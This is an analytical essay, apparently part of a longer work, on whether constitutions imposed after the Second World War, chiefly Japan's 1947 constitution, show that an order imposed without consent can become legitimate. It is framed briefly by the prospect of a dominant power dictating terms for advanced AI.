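# Imposed constitutions in postwar Japan and Germany as precedents for legitimate imposition

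## What an imposed constitution is, and what it means for one to be accepted

A constitution is imposed when an outside power largely decides its content or whether it is adopted. The two best-known examples date from the years after the Second World War. In Japan, the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, the American Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), drafted most of the constitution that took effect in 1947. The abbreviation SCAP also refers to his headquarters in Tokyo. In western Germany, the American, British and French occupiers let German politicians write the Basic Law of 1949 but set terms it had to meet. The Basic Law has been the constitution of united Germany since 1990. Neither people could freely choose whether to live on the victors' terms, yet both constitutions are still in force, and most Japanese and Germans treat them as rightful.

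Do postwar Japan and West Germany show that an order imposed without consent can become legitimate? The question matters for any occupation that ends with a new constitution, and now also for advanced AI. If a company or government gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to let it dominate the world, it might dictate an AI settlement, meaning a lasting arrangement of who controls advanced AI and on what terms everyone else lives with it. A defender of such a settlement could argue that people in Japan and West Germany came to accept an imposed order, and that people might do so again. The strength of that argument depends on what happened in the two countries and why, and on the meaning of some words that people use loosely, especially "imposed" and "accepted".

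### Degrees of imposition

In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (2008), a study of constitution making in occupied states, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggest that foreign influence probably varies continuously. At one extreme, an outside power writes the whole text and orders the local government to adopt it. In intermediate cases, local politicians write the text, but the outsider sets conditions beforehand, keeps a veto over the finished draft, or presses the drafters on individual clauses. At the other extreme, foreigners only give advice. One of the study's milder cases is Sudan, where outsiders took a large part in the peace talks but then had little direct part in the constitutional bargain that rested on them.

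Noah Feldman, an American law professor who advised on Iraq's interim constitution, divides imposed constitutions by period instead, in a 2005 article that Tecimer summarises in *Scholarship in "Plain English"*. The United States used the old-fashioned kind of imposition on Germany and Japan, where it drafted the new constitution itself, and Feldman thinks that kind is over. The newer kind also happens under occupation, but commitment to democratic self-determination is now widespread, so the people who will live under the constitution have to help make it. Outsiders then put pressure on the local process. In Iraq, for instance, American evangelicals got President George W. Bush to call Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, and urge the inclusion of a full right to freedom of religion and conscience.

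Feldman's contrast between older and newer imposed constitutions is useful, but it is safer to read it as describing two methods, dictating a text and constraining its authors, since an occupier could use either in any decade. Japan is mostly a case of dictation. West Germany in 1949 is mostly a case of constraint and looks more like Feldman's newer kind, because Germans wrote the Basic Law under conditions set by three foreign governments.

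In the statistical work, an "occupation constitution" is any constitution that a country adopts during a foreign military occupation or shortly after it; Elkins and colleagues allow three years. This definition is easy to apply to two centuries of cases because it depends only on timing. But an occupied country can write its constitution with little interference, so an occupation constitution may be barely imposed.

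David Law argues in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* that Japan's constitution was "never truly imposed", because the political leaders who opposed significant revision must be distinguished from the Japanese people. If the victors overrode the cabinet and gave the population something that much of it wanted, they imposed the constitution on the cabinet more than on the country. This argument has some merit, but a people can want a reform and still have had no real chance to reject it.

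Theorists usually trace a constitution's authority to its origin. *The Law and Legitimacy of Imposed Constitutions* (Albert, Contiades and Fotiadou, 2018) starts from the common picture of a constitution as the product of a people's free will. The people hold constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, and the text binds because they used it. An imposed constitution has no such origin, or only a weak form of it. If authority comes only from origin, an imposed constitution cannot make up for this later, however well it works. Japan and Germany are the obvious cases for examining whether something else can supply authority later.

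### Endurance, acceptance and legitimacy

Someone who calls the Japanese constitution a success may be making one of several claims. The most modest is that it has endured, whatever people think of it. A stronger claim is that it is accepted, meaning that most people living under it treat it as rightful. The strongest is that it is legitimate, meaning that the order it established has a moral right to rule.

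Being in force, being accepted and having a right to rule are different things, and one can easily exist without another. A junta's constitution can stay in force for forty years while most of the country loathes it. A caste system can have the sincere agreement of most people who live in it, including some at the bottom, without having any right to rule.

A constitution's endurance can be measured by counting the years it stays in force. Measuring its acceptance requires surveys, votes, and evidence of whether people follow the rules when doing so is against their interests. Legitimacy cannot be measured. Acceptance may be evidence of it, but how much evidence is a question for moral philosophy that a country's record cannot answer alone. It is easy to lose this distinction when reading the comparative research. Elkins and colleagues put "successful" in quotation marks and add "or at least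 durable", which is the more accurate description because they count years in force.

### Why a group keeps to a bargain it did not choose

No one stands above the parties to a constitution to enforce it, as a court can enforce a contract between two firms. Elkins and colleagues conclude that a lasting constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every group able to overturn it must prefer to keep it. Some groups will do worse under it than others, but the constitution survives as long as even those groups think they are better off keeping it than taking their chances on a new one.

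A little arithmetic makes the condition exact. Take a group that could try to overthrow the order by force. Let p be its chance of winning the fight. It keeps to the bargain when

value inside the bargain ≥ p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing) − (cost of fighting)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the group and losing is worth 0, the group has a 0.4 chance of winning, and fighting reduces its payoff by 10 whether it wins or loses. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 − 10 = 30, so the group will stay for anything worth 30 or more. This is a simplified illustration of an argument that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton take from the political scientist Barry Weingast and state in words.

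The same test applies to the group's rival. If the first group wins with probability 0.4, the rival wins with probability 0.6, and with the same stakes and losses from fighting it will want 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Together the two groups need 80. If peace under the constitution is worth 100 in total, it can satisfy both with 20 left over, which is the amount they would have lost by fighting. A split of 40 and 60 would hold, but under a split of 20 and 80 the first group would rather fight, because it expects 30 from fighting. These demands also depend on each side's estimate of its chances. If the first group becomes overconfident and puts its chances at 0.7, it will demand 60, and the two demands will add up to 110, which no division of 100 can meet.

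A foreign army changes the numbers for as long as it stays. The first group's chance of winning might drop to 0.05 and the cost of fighting might rise to 40. A fight is then worth 5 − 40 = −35, so the group will accept nearly any terms, including the share of 20 that it would otherwise reject. When the army leaves, the old numbers return and the group wants 30 again. An occupation constitution can therefore look stable for years even though a local group intends to break it at the first opportunity. Elkins and colleagues argue, without using figures, that once the enforcing power leaves, the local players are in a new strategic situation in which violations meet little apparent opposition. Feldman (2006), in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion*, similarly argues that outside pressure is temporary by definition, so a constitution must rest on local self-interest if it is to succeed.

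Drafters can raise the left-hand side of the inequality by limiting what government can do. *The Stability of Constitutions*, an essay on the website Law & Liberty, describes such limits as a way of lowering the stakes of politics. If the party in power cannot confiscate property or close churches, its opponents have less to fear from losing an election, and living under the constitution is worth more to them even when they are out of office. In the example, such guarantees might raise the first group's share from 20 to 35, enough to make fighting the worse option.

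The inequality does not include who wrote the constitution, so a text that foreigners dictated can pass the test and one that a freely elected assembly wrote can fail it. This makes the theory useful for studying imposed constitutions, but it also limits the theory. A group that stays because fighting would be worse is enduring the order, and may resent it for generations.

### What a written text adds

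So far the groups have acted as single players, but ordinary citizens find it harder to act together. If a government begins to break the rules, everyone might gain by resisting together, but a person who resists alone achieves nothing and may be imprisoned or killed. Citizens also want different things and know little about what others want, so they may not agree that a violation has taken place. As a result, nobody is likely to resist. Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), models the protection of rights as this kind of coordination problem and argues that democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

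A written constitution helps citizens coordinate by supplying what game theorists call a focal point, a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to. If only a vague custom discourages presidents from staying too long, some citizens will object after eight years and others after fifteen, and no one knows when the rest will join in. But a president who announces a third term despite a written two-term limit breaks the rule on a particular day, and everybody knows that everybody else has seen it. Resistance is then less risky because more people can expect others to join them, and a president who foresees this has a reason not to try.

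For the clause to work, people have to know it and respect it. Elkins and colleagues think that both are less likely at first under an occupation constitution. A small circle of occupiers and local elites tends to draft it, so the public learns little about its contents, and foreign rules are less likely to match what people already believe about the proper limits of government. Wounded national feeling after a war makes people even less inclined to respect it. Citizens who expect a foreign army to punish violations also have little reason to organise and may lose the habit of watching their rulers.

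They take Cuba as a cautionary example from the legal scholar Paul Carrington. The Cuban constitution of 1902 included the Platt Amendment, an American provision under which the United States would intervene if Cuba's democratic institutions failed. The provision was meant to prevent disorder, but Cuban factions refused to compromise with one another because each could hope to bring the Americans in on its own side. By this reasoning, Japan and West Germany should also have turned out badly.

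### The law of occupation

International law was also against remaking an occupied country. Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupier must restore public order "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". *Preoccupied with occupation* (Arai-Takahashi 2012) explains that this is because an occupier is only a temporary custodian and does not acquire sovereignty. Replacing a constitution goes well beyond custody, so the victors of 1945 needed a way around the rule.

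Many lawyers justified the Allies' changes to German law by debellatio, the doctrine that total defeat can end a state. Dinstein explains in *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation* that if the enemy state collapses completely, the war ends and so does the legal regime of occupation, including the duty to preserve local law. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1945 that Germany had ceased to exist as a state because it no longer had any government. Others disagreed, and Arai-Takahashi recounts that some held that sovereignty still lay with the German people while the Allies exercised it. Some relied instead on the Hague rules, which require an occupier to respect local law "unless absolutely prevented", and reasoned that leaving Nazi race laws in force would have endangered the occupiers' own security. Debellatio soon fell out of use because lawyers could not reconcile it with the self-determination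 of peoples in the United Nations Charter, so later occupiers could not rely on it.

Debellatio fits Japan much less well. Elkins and colleagues apply it to both countries, but the Japanese state had not collapsed. Skokanic, in *The Hidden Logic of the US Occupation of Japan*, stresses that Japan surrendered with all its government institutions intact, before Allied troops had set foot on the mainland, and that the surrender document presented this as a voluntary submission to MacArthur's authority. Arai-Takahashi therefore bases the American power to reform Japan on that document. It was an agreement of a sort, but Japan signed it soon after atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities. Because the Japanese government had survived, MacArthur could work through its cabinet when he decided he wanted a new constitution.

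## Japan, 1945 to 1947: how the constitution was drafted and adopted

MacArthur at first left the writing to the Japanese, and the cabinet worked on its own revision from October 1945 to the end of January 1946. He told his staff to write a complete constitution only after a newspaper revealed how little the cabinet meant to change. The staff finished in about a week, and the cabinet then presented the staff's text to the country as Japanese work.

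### The surrender terms and the Matsumoto draft

The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945, which set out the surrender terms of the United States, Britain and China, required Japan to strengthen democratic tendencies and respect fundamental human rights. It promised that the occupying forces would leave once Japan had a peaceful and responsible government, established "in accordance with the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". The declaration did not mention the emperor. The National Diet Library's *Popular Sovereignty and the Emperor System* recounts that the Japanese government tried to accept the terms on the understanding that he would remain a sovereign ruler. The Allies answered that he would be subject to the Supreme Commander and that the people would decide Japan's ultimate form of government. Japan accepted on 14 August, and the emperor announced that the *kokutai*, the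 national polity built around his dynasty, had survived. The two sides therefore began the occupation with different ideas of what Japan had agreed to.

Under Japan's existing constitution, the Meiji Constitution of 1889, the emperor was sovereign. On 4 October 1945 MacArthur discussed reforming it with Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, and a week later with the new prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara. Shidehara's cabinet had little wish for reform, according to the National Diet Library's *Part 1 Military Defeat and Efforts to Reform the Constitution*, but it did not want to leave the subject to Konoe. On 25 October it put a minister of state, Joji Matsumoto, in charge of a committee to study the matter. MacArthur disowned Konoe's project on 1 November, amid complaints about Konoe's part in the war.

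Matsumoto told the Diet, Japan's parliament, in December that the emperor would keep his sovereignty. The outline he eventually gave SCAP, the *Gist of the Revision of the Constitution*, changed the description of the emperor from "sacred and inviolable" to "supreme and inviolable" and renamed the army and navy "the armed forces". It protected religious freedom only within the limits of peace and order, and ordinary laws could still restrict other rights. A House of Senators, with some members appointed by the emperor, would replace the House of Peers.

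The outline contained some reforms. Ministers would answer to the Diet even for the supreme command of the armed forces, which parliament had not controlled before the war. A minister who lost a confidence vote would have to resign unless the cabinet dissolved the lower house, and the lower house could override the upper house by passing a bill three times with a two-thirds majority. These would have been serious reforms in 1930, but they did not change the emperor's sovereignty, which was the central question after a lost war fought in his name.

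Other Japanese were willing to go much further. The Constitution Investigation Association, a private group of leftists, scholars and constitutional lawyers, published a draft on 26 December 1945 that gave sovereignty to the people, limited the emperor to a ceremonial role and provided for equality of the sexes. Gluck (2019), in *Japan's Constitution Across Time and Space*, counts it as the first of twelve Japanese drafts submitted to the occupation. The Communists wanted a republic, while the two main conservative parties, the Liberals and the Progressives, wanted only slight changes to the Meiji Constitution.

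Lieutenant Colonel Milo Rowell of SCAP's Government Section, which dealt with political reform, reviewed the Association's draft closely in a memorandum of 11 January 1946, *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group*. He called its provisions "democratic and acceptable" but asked for several additions, including protection against imprisonment without charge, a power for courts to strike down laws, and a popular vote on every constitutional amendment. Historians had long noticed that the Association's draft resembled the later American one, and the memorandum explained why when it came to light in 1959. The National Diet Library now credits the private draft with great influence on SCAP's text. Some of what the Americans later gave the cabinet had therefore come from Japanese authors whom the cabinet had ignored.

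### The leak and the week of drafting

On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a draft from Matsumoto's committee. The draft was almost identical to a version the committee considered fairly liberal, but the *Mainichi* and other papers attacked it as too conservative. The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries* treats the leak as the point when SCAP gave up on the cabinet.

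MacArthur also had reason to hurry, because the Far Eastern Commission, an Allied body that would set policy for Japan, was due to start work on 26 February. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in December to create it. China and the Soviet Union would both have seats, and several Allied governments wanted to try the emperor as a war criminal. MacArthur had decided to keep him on the throne because he expected the occupation to run more smoothly that way. On the day of the leak, with less than four weeks left before the Commission started work, Brigadier General Courtney Whitney, the head of the Government Section, advised MacArthur that he had full authority over constitutional reform until the Commission made a decision about it.

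Two days later MacArthur gave Whitney a short note listing what the constitution had to contain. The note, *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*, made the emperor head of state and continued his dynasty, but required him to use his powers under the constitution and in response to the basic will of the people. Japan had to give up war, even for "preserving its own security", and could never have an army, navy or air force. The third point ended the feudal system and the nobility's political privileges, and required the budget to follow the British system.

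The Government Section started work on 4 February, with separate committees for the chapters and a steering committee above them. Beer puts the group at about twenty Americans in *The Constitution of Japan, at the Founding and 50 Years Later* (1997). None was a specialist in constitutional law, although several had law or other advanced degrees and one had sat in Congress. Beate Sirota, who was 22, drafted provisions on the equality of women that went beyond anything in the American constitution.

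During the week of drafting, the steering committee cut a sentence saying that a line of emperors would "reign" over the nation, because the Japanese equivalent also suggested governing. The emperor became "the symbol of the State and of the Unity of the People". MacArthur made one significant change to the finished draft. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003) reports that he removed a clause that would have barred any later amendment from reducing the new freedoms. Although he was ready to dictate the constitution, this change left future Japanese majorities free to undo even its bill of rights.

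Elkins and colleagues point out that the Americans kept a monarch and designed a parliamentary government instead of copying their own institutions. This suggests that the Americans wanted a constitution that would work in Japan more than they wanted an American one.

Matsumoto sent SCAP his outline on 8 February, though the cabinet had not formally approved it. Nobody in the government knew that SCAP was already halfway through writing its own draft.

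### 13 February 1946

On 13 February, Whitney went to the official residence of the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, with three of his officers, Rowell, Charles Kades and Alfred Hussey. Yoshida and Matsumoto were ready to discuss the Matsumoto draft. According to the officers' *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946), Whitney told them at once that their draft was "wholly unacceptable", handed over copies of the American one and went out into the garden while they read it. When a Japanese aide joined him there, Whitney remarked, six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, that he and his officers were "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy".

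Back inside, Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur had been protecting the emperor from demands for a war crimes investigation but was "not omnipotent". Accepting the new constitution, he said, would make the emperor "practically unassailable" and bring the end of the occupation closer. He also told them that the draft was the last chance for Japan's conservatives to stay in power and their "only hope of survival". MacArthur did not require the ministers to sponsor it, but if they refused, he would put it before the people himself.

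The two ministers said they would have to consult the prime minister. Matsumoto raised one objection, to the single-chamber parliament, which he thought would let each new majority swing to an extreme. Whitney answered that MacArthur would consider the point and that the government could change details as long as it kept all the basic principles.

The record is good evidence of the pressure, even though it comes only from the American side and the Americans who wrote it plainly enjoyed the scene, because they had no reason to invent threats that reflect badly on their own general. In the following days the cabinet tested whether the principles were fixed. On 16 February Whitney wrote to Yoshida's aide that others might force a far harsher constitution on Japan from outside. Matsumoto sent a written defence of his draft two days later, to no effect. Shidehara saw MacArthur on 21 February and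 got the same answer as his ministers, and the cabinet gave in on the 22nd.

### Why both sides hid the authorship

As the meeting ended, Yoshida asked the Americans to keep the matter secret. Whitney replied that they had kept it secret for the ministers' "convenience and protection, not for that of the Supreme Commander". This was only partly true, since MacArthur had at least as much to hide.

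The Far Eastern Commission would soon have authority over constitutional change. If an American general openly dictated a constitution just before it met, he would pre-empt his own allies and break the Potsdam promise about the freely expressed will of the people. The Commission would find it much harder to reject a draft that the Japanese government had published as its own. The cabinet wanted to protect the throne. If the government itself proposed to make the emperor a symbol, the Allies would have less reason to put him on trial, and conservatives could tell their supporters that they had saved the dynasty. Ishizuka (2019), in *Constitutional Reform in Japan*, adds that the ministers had hardly any choice about this part either, because the occupation compelled them to present the document as a Japanese initiative.

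The pretence failed abroad almost immediately. The cabinet surprised Washington on 6 March by publishing an outline with a statement of support from MacArthur. The Commission's members could see that SCAP had been deeply involved, and they were furious. According to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, the State Department had to promise the members that they would see the constitution before it became law.

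In the autumn of 1945 MacArthur ordered the Japanese government to end its own censorship, but the occupation continued to censor the press. Newspapers could debate the contents of the draft constitution but could not report SCAP's part in writing it. *Legislative Process*, an overview of the dispute, notes that critics of the constitution have ever since used these restrictions to question whether the public and the Diet really approved it. The critics have a point, because Japanese who welcomed the draft in the spring of 1946 had been told it was their own government's proposal.

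### Putting it into Japanese

The cabinet decided on 26 February to write a Japanese version and had until 11 March to submit it. Matsumoto and two officials of the Bureau of Legislation finished on 2 March and used the chance to soften the text. They left out the preamble, which stated that the people were sovereign. In the first article they based the emperor's position on the "supreme will" of the people, a vaguer expression than "sovereign will".

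Matsumoto and one of the officials, Tatsuo Sato, took this version to SCAP on the morning of 4 March. That evening Sato and the Government Section started on a final text, working through the night and into the following afternoon. The Americans put the preamble back and restored most of the first article, but "supreme will" remained. The outline that the cabinet published on 6 March followed the agreed English text, with the Japanese wording written to fit it. This may help explain why critics still complain that the constitution, especially its preamble, reads like a translation.

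The Japanese side also won some larger changes. It got its second chamber, although the members had to be elected. It got rid of a clause in SCAP's *Constitution of Japan* (1946) that gave the state the ultimate title to land and natural resources. It also had explicit protection for foreigners removed, so Japanese influence did not always make the text more liberal. Yosha Bunko's *Aliens and the Constitution* traces that removal through the successive drafts.

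### The election and the Diet

Voters elected a new House of Representatives on 10 April 1946, and women could vote for the first time. The Far Eastern Commission had asked MacArthur to postpone the election because people had had so little time to consider the draft constitution, but he refused. He later said he had hurried because he wanted the election to serve as a plebiscite on the constitution. It was a poor substitute for a plebiscite because the outline had been public for only five weeks, the full text in colloquial Japanese appeared a week after the vote, and the ballot had no separate question about the constitution. According to a press report of the time, reproduced in TimeGhost's *General election in Japan (4-10-46)*, MacArthur's decrees had barred almost all the better-known politicians, and most of the candidates were unknown.

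Yoshida became prime minister in May and sent the bill to the Diet on 20 June as an amendment under Article 73 of the Meiji Constitution. This meant that the emperor, who held sovereignty under that constitution, was formally proposing to give it up. MacArthur and the Commission both wanted this legal continuity. In May the Commission had also called for full debate and a procedure that showed the free will of the Japanese people.

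Much of the debate was about whether the *kokutai* had changed. Tokujiro Kanamori, the minister in charge of the bill, argued that only the form of government was changing and that the deeper national polity, the people's unity in their devotion to the emperor, would continue. This let conservatives vote for the bill with a clear conscience, but it alarmed Kades, who asked for a written explanation and then insisted that the text state plainly where sovereignty lay. The final version of the first article contains the phrase "the people with whom resides sovereign power".

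A subcommittee under Hitoshi Ashida, with members from several parties, worked out the other amendments in thirteen closed meetings between 25 July and 20 August. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 24 August by 421 votes to 8. The House of Peers approved it on 6 October with further changes, and the lower house accepted these the next day with 5 members against. The emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947.

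The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists the amendments by the house that made them. But the house that adopted a change was not always its source, and the changes look different when they are arranged by who wanted them:

| Subject | SCAP draft, February 1946 | Final constitution | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | One chamber | Two elected chambers | The cabinet |
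| Land and resources | Ultimate title with the state | No such clause | Japanese drafters |
| Foreigners | Explicit equal protection | No such clause | Japanese drafters |
| Living standards | General duty to promote welfare | A right to minimum standards of living | Members of the Diet |
| People acquitted after detention | Nothing | Compensation from the state | Members of the Diet |
| Ban on armed forces | Stated without a purpose | Introduced by "to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" | Ashida's subcommittee |
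| Sovereignty | "Sovereign will" of the people | "Sovereign power" resides with the people | Kades, after the Japanese had blurred it |
| Ministers | No rule about soldiers | All must be civilians | The Commission, through SCAP |

The Diet added a clause on compensation for people who are acquitted, even though Rowell had recommended deleting a similar provision from the private draft of December 1945. He thought the police would extort even more confessions to avoid costly acquittals. On the right to minimum standards of living, too, the legislators did more than copy. The rule that ministers must be civilians, by contrast, was inserted by the House of Peers at SCAP's request, and the drafters then had to settle on a Japanese word for "civilian".

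Beer counts over thirty major changes by the Japanese and concludes that the United States did not impose the constitution. He also writes that the House approved it "without American interference", which is hard to reconcile with Kades's demand on sovereignty. Several of the changes mattered to ordinary people, but none altered the principles MacArthur treated as settled: popular sovereignty, an emperor without political power, guaranteed fundamental rights and the renunciation of war.

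### Who proposed Article 9

The renunciation of war became Article 9, and people still argue over whose idea it was. MacArthur's note of 3 February is the earliest known instruction to put it in the constitution. But MacArthur later said that Shidehara, the Japanese prime minister, had suggested it to him at a meeting on 24 January. If so, the constitution's most unusual provision was a Japanese proposal, and it would be odd to call it imposed. Yoshida maintained that the idea was entirely MacArthur's, and the historian Richard Finn agreed that it was "almost certainly" MacArthur's.

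*Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* (2015) proposes a third man, Toshio Shiratori, a former ambassador to Italy who was in prison awaiting trial as a war criminal. In December 1945 Shiratori wrote to Yoshida suggesting that the constitution include a promise by the emperor never to make his subjects fight, and a right for citizens to refuse military service. Yoshida passed the letter to Shidehara, and it reached SCAP by 20 January, four days before the meeting with MacArthur. The article's author, a biographer of Shiratori, thinks Shidehara probably took the idea from the letter and gave it to MacArthur as his own. The dates fit, but nobody has shown that Shidehara or MacArthur drew on the letter.

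The actions of Shidehara and his ministers in February count against the idea that he was the source of the clause. Matsumoto's outline, submitted two weeks after the supposed conversation, still provided for armed forces. When MacArthur told Shidehara on 21 February that Japan could take moral leadership by renouncing war, Shidehara answered that other countries might not follow, an odd response if the idea had been his. He may have spoken in January about renouncing war as an ideal and been surprised to find it in a legal text, which would help explain both men's behaviour. In any case, MacArthur made renouncing war a condition. The final article omitted the part of his note that ruled out war even for self-preservation. This omission and Ashida's added phrase allowed later governments to argue that Japan could defend itself.

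### What the public wanted

The case that ordinary Japanese welcomed the reforms depends heavily on opinion polls. One poll illustrates both the value and the limits of this evidence. At the beginning of 1946 the Public Opinion Research Institute in Tokyo distributed 5,000 questionnaires to people in politics, business, education, religion and law, and to some workers and students. The *Mainichi* printed the results on 4 February, the day the Government Section began drafting. The occupation's Allied Translator and Interpreter Section translated them into English in its *Press translations*, Political Series 0284 (1946).

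| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What should the emperor's position be? | Moral figurehead outside government, 45%; sharing power with the Diet, 28%; unchanged, 16%; no emperor, 9% |
| What should happen to the House of Peers? | Replace it with another kind of second chamber, 67%; a single people's parliament, 18%; keep it, 2.5% |
| Who should prepare the revision? | A committee elected by the people, 53%; a committee of the Diet, 24%; the emperor, as the Meiji Constitution provided, 20% |

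The translation gives the number of replies as 1,240, but the answers to the question about procedure add up to 2,396, which fits the translation's statement that about half the recipients replied. The institute chose whom to ask, and the newspaper described those who answered as people of quite high intellectual level. Farmers or widowed factory workers may have thought differently. The questionnaire also predated the SCAP draft, and none of the four questions was about war or individual rights.

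The poll, for what it is worth, counts against the Matsumoto draft. About 54 per cent of respondents opposed giving the emperor any political power, including those who wanted no emperor at all, while 44 per cent would have left him some. This was a modest majority for the main American reform. On the second chamber, however, Matsumoto was closer to the respondents than SCAP was. The procedure Japan followed, an amendment submitted by the emperor, was the least popular of the three main choices.

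### Who was imposed upon

David Law uses evidence of this kind to distinguish the views of Japan's leaders from those of its people. In *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution*, he writes that polls before and after adoption showed support for a symbolic emperor, a stronger Diet, reform or abolition of the House of Peers, and better protection of rights. He argues that the Americans took care to draft something the public would like, while the cabinet did not, and adds that none of these reforms were in the Matsumoto draft. That is an exaggeration, since Matsumoto proposed replacing the House of Peers and making ministers answer to the Diet, but his draft fell well short of what the public wanted.

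In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, Law calls what MacArthur did "agenda control". Under the Meiji Constitution, only the emperor could propose an amendment. In practice, this gave the cabinet a veto over reform, because the Diet could not vote on even a popular idea unless the cabinet brought it forward. MacArthur took over the power to decide what the Diet voted on. On this view, the 421 votes for the new constitution became possible once the cabinet could no longer block reform.

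Agenda control is a good description, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Law draws. Suppose most people would have preferred a constitution written by an elected assembly to the SCAP draft, and the SCAP draft to the Meiji Constitution. Whoever controls the agenda can offer only the last two, and the SCAP draft will win by a landslide. That result shows that people preferred the draft to the Meiji Constitution, but not that they would have chosen it if they had been free to write their own. In fact, 53 per cent of the institute's respondents had asked for an elected committee to write one.

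Sasaki (2018), in *The Constitution Must Be Defended*, stresses that the Diet was one of the institutions through which the Americans ruled Japan and could not decide against their will. SCAP had to approve every proposed change. Sasaki nonetheless defends the constitution for what it has done since. He also gives a fair account of the legal scholar Shoichi Koseki, who sees the constitution as a joint work by the occupiers and those Japanese who wanted democracy, and who points to the private drafts and the Diet's additions. Koseki's evidence establishes that Japanese people helped to shape the constitution, but no Japanese institution could have refused it.

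One of the few people to object openly was Tatsukichi Minobe, a liberal constitutional scholar who had been driven out of the Diet in 1935 over his theories. He was the only member of the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, to oppose the draft there. Sasaki reports that Minobe complained that the occupiers and the government had prepared it in the name of the people, while the people and the Diet had little power over its contents. Just before the House of Peers voted, Yoshida wrote privately to his father-in-law that the constitution had its faults but that in the circumstances there was no alternative but to be satisfied with it, according to the National Diet Library.

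Law is probably right that the leadership lost more than the public did, and that much of the public was glad of the result. But the occupiers still imposed the constitution on the public, because they fixed its principles, concealed their authorship and left nobody in Japan able to refuse it. On 13 February Whitney had told the ministers that MacArthur wanted the Japanese people to be free to choose between this constitution and one without its principles. The ministers then sponsored the draft themselves, so MacArthur did not have to offer that choice. Shortly after the constitution was adopted, he raised the possibility of a referendum, but according to Law the Japanese government turned it down. Yoshida saw no point in a vote, because he thought public opinion was "diametrically opposed" to any revision.

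## Japan since 1947: why the constitution has lasted unamended

The Japanese constitution took effect on 3 May 1947 and has not been amended since. No other constitution in force has gone so long without an amendment. The Allies expected Japan to reconsider the text within two years, but the Japanese government did not take the opportunity.

### The review that Japan let pass

On 17 October 1946, ten days after the Diet's final vote on the new constitution, the Allied governments on the Far Eastern Commission agreed unanimously that Japan should review it. Under the Commission's *Provisions for the Review of a New Japanese Constitution* (1946), the Diet would do so between one and two years after the constitution took effect, between 3 May 1948 and 3 May 1949. The Commission would carry out its own review in the same period and could also require a referendum to find out whether the constitution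 expressed the free will of the Japanese people.

The Commission's members disagreed about when to tell the Japanese about the review. The Australian member wanted to announce it by the promulgation in November, because the Japanese were planning elaborate ceremonies and might accuse the Commission of bad faith if they heard about it afterwards. The American member answered that MacArthur did not want to condemn the constitution in Japanese eyes at the moment of its adoption, and the others agreed to consult him first.

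MacArthur offered Prime Minister Yoshida a review of the constitution in his *Letter from Douglas MacArthur to Prime Minister dated 3 January 1947*, explaining that the Allies wanted to remove any doubt that it expressed "both the free and considered will of the Japanese people". Yoshida replied three days later that he had "carefully noted the contents", according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*. Accounts differ on when the public found out. Kawagishi's *The Constitution of Japan* (2003) dates the first newspaper reports to March 1947, while the Library dates the Commission's announcement to 20 March 1948. On either date, voters heard of the offer after the emperor had promulgated the constitution but before the review period opened.

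In August 1948 the government of Hitoshi Ashida, whose subcommittee had amended the draft constitution two years earlier, started preparing a review, and a Diet committee examined some of the articles. A financial scandal then brought Ashida down, and Yoshida returned to power. In April 1949, a month before the review deadline, Yoshida said he had no intention of amending the constitution.

Most of the people who had amendments ready in 1949 were progressives. Kawagishi describes a plan published that March by the Public Law Research Group. It would have opened the constitution with popular sovereignty instead of the emperor, and called him an "emblem" because "symbol" sounded mysterious. It would also have removed the references to "public welfare" that officials might use to restrict rights, and reworded Article 9 so nobody could read it as allowing a war of self-defence. A group at the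 University of Tokyo published proposals in June, too late for the review.

Kawagishi argues that any imposition ended with the defeat and the early occupation, because the conservatives then passed up a chance to propose their own changes. That is too generous to the occupiers. The occupation lasted until April 1952, and a Commission that included the Soviet Union and China would have run its own review alongside the Diet's. In 1949 a cabinet had no hope of restoring the emperor's powers, and it had some reason to fear that the Allies would push the other way. Still, Yoshida's government also turned down a referendum, so his political heirs can hardly blame the Americans alone for the lack of a popular vote.

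### A bargain between left and right

After 1952 conservative politicians campaigned openly for a constitution of Japan's own. They wanted the emperor to be head of state, public welfare to rank above individual rights, and armed forces that could fight in self-defence. In 1955 the main conservative parties merged into the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since and has long sought revision. A commission on the constitution, created in 1956, deliberated for several years without reaching a consensus.

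Elkins and colleagues explain the lack of amendments as a bargain in which each side had something to lose. Conservatives cared most about the emperor, whom the constitution had kept on the throne, while the left cared most about Article 9, which it saw as protection against a return of militarism. The Socialists never had the votes to abolish the throne or change the economic system. But they received some of the system's benefits, and they were better off defending the existing text than reopening negotiations in which they could lose Article 9.

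Article 96 requires two-thirds of all the members of each house to propose an amendment. The lower house elected in 1958 had 467 members, so proposing one took 312 votes and 156 opponents could block it. The Socialists had won 166 seats, enough to block an amendment on their own. The LDP was also split between revisionists, such as Nobusuke Kishi, and pragmatists who followed Yoshida, such as Hayato Ikeda.

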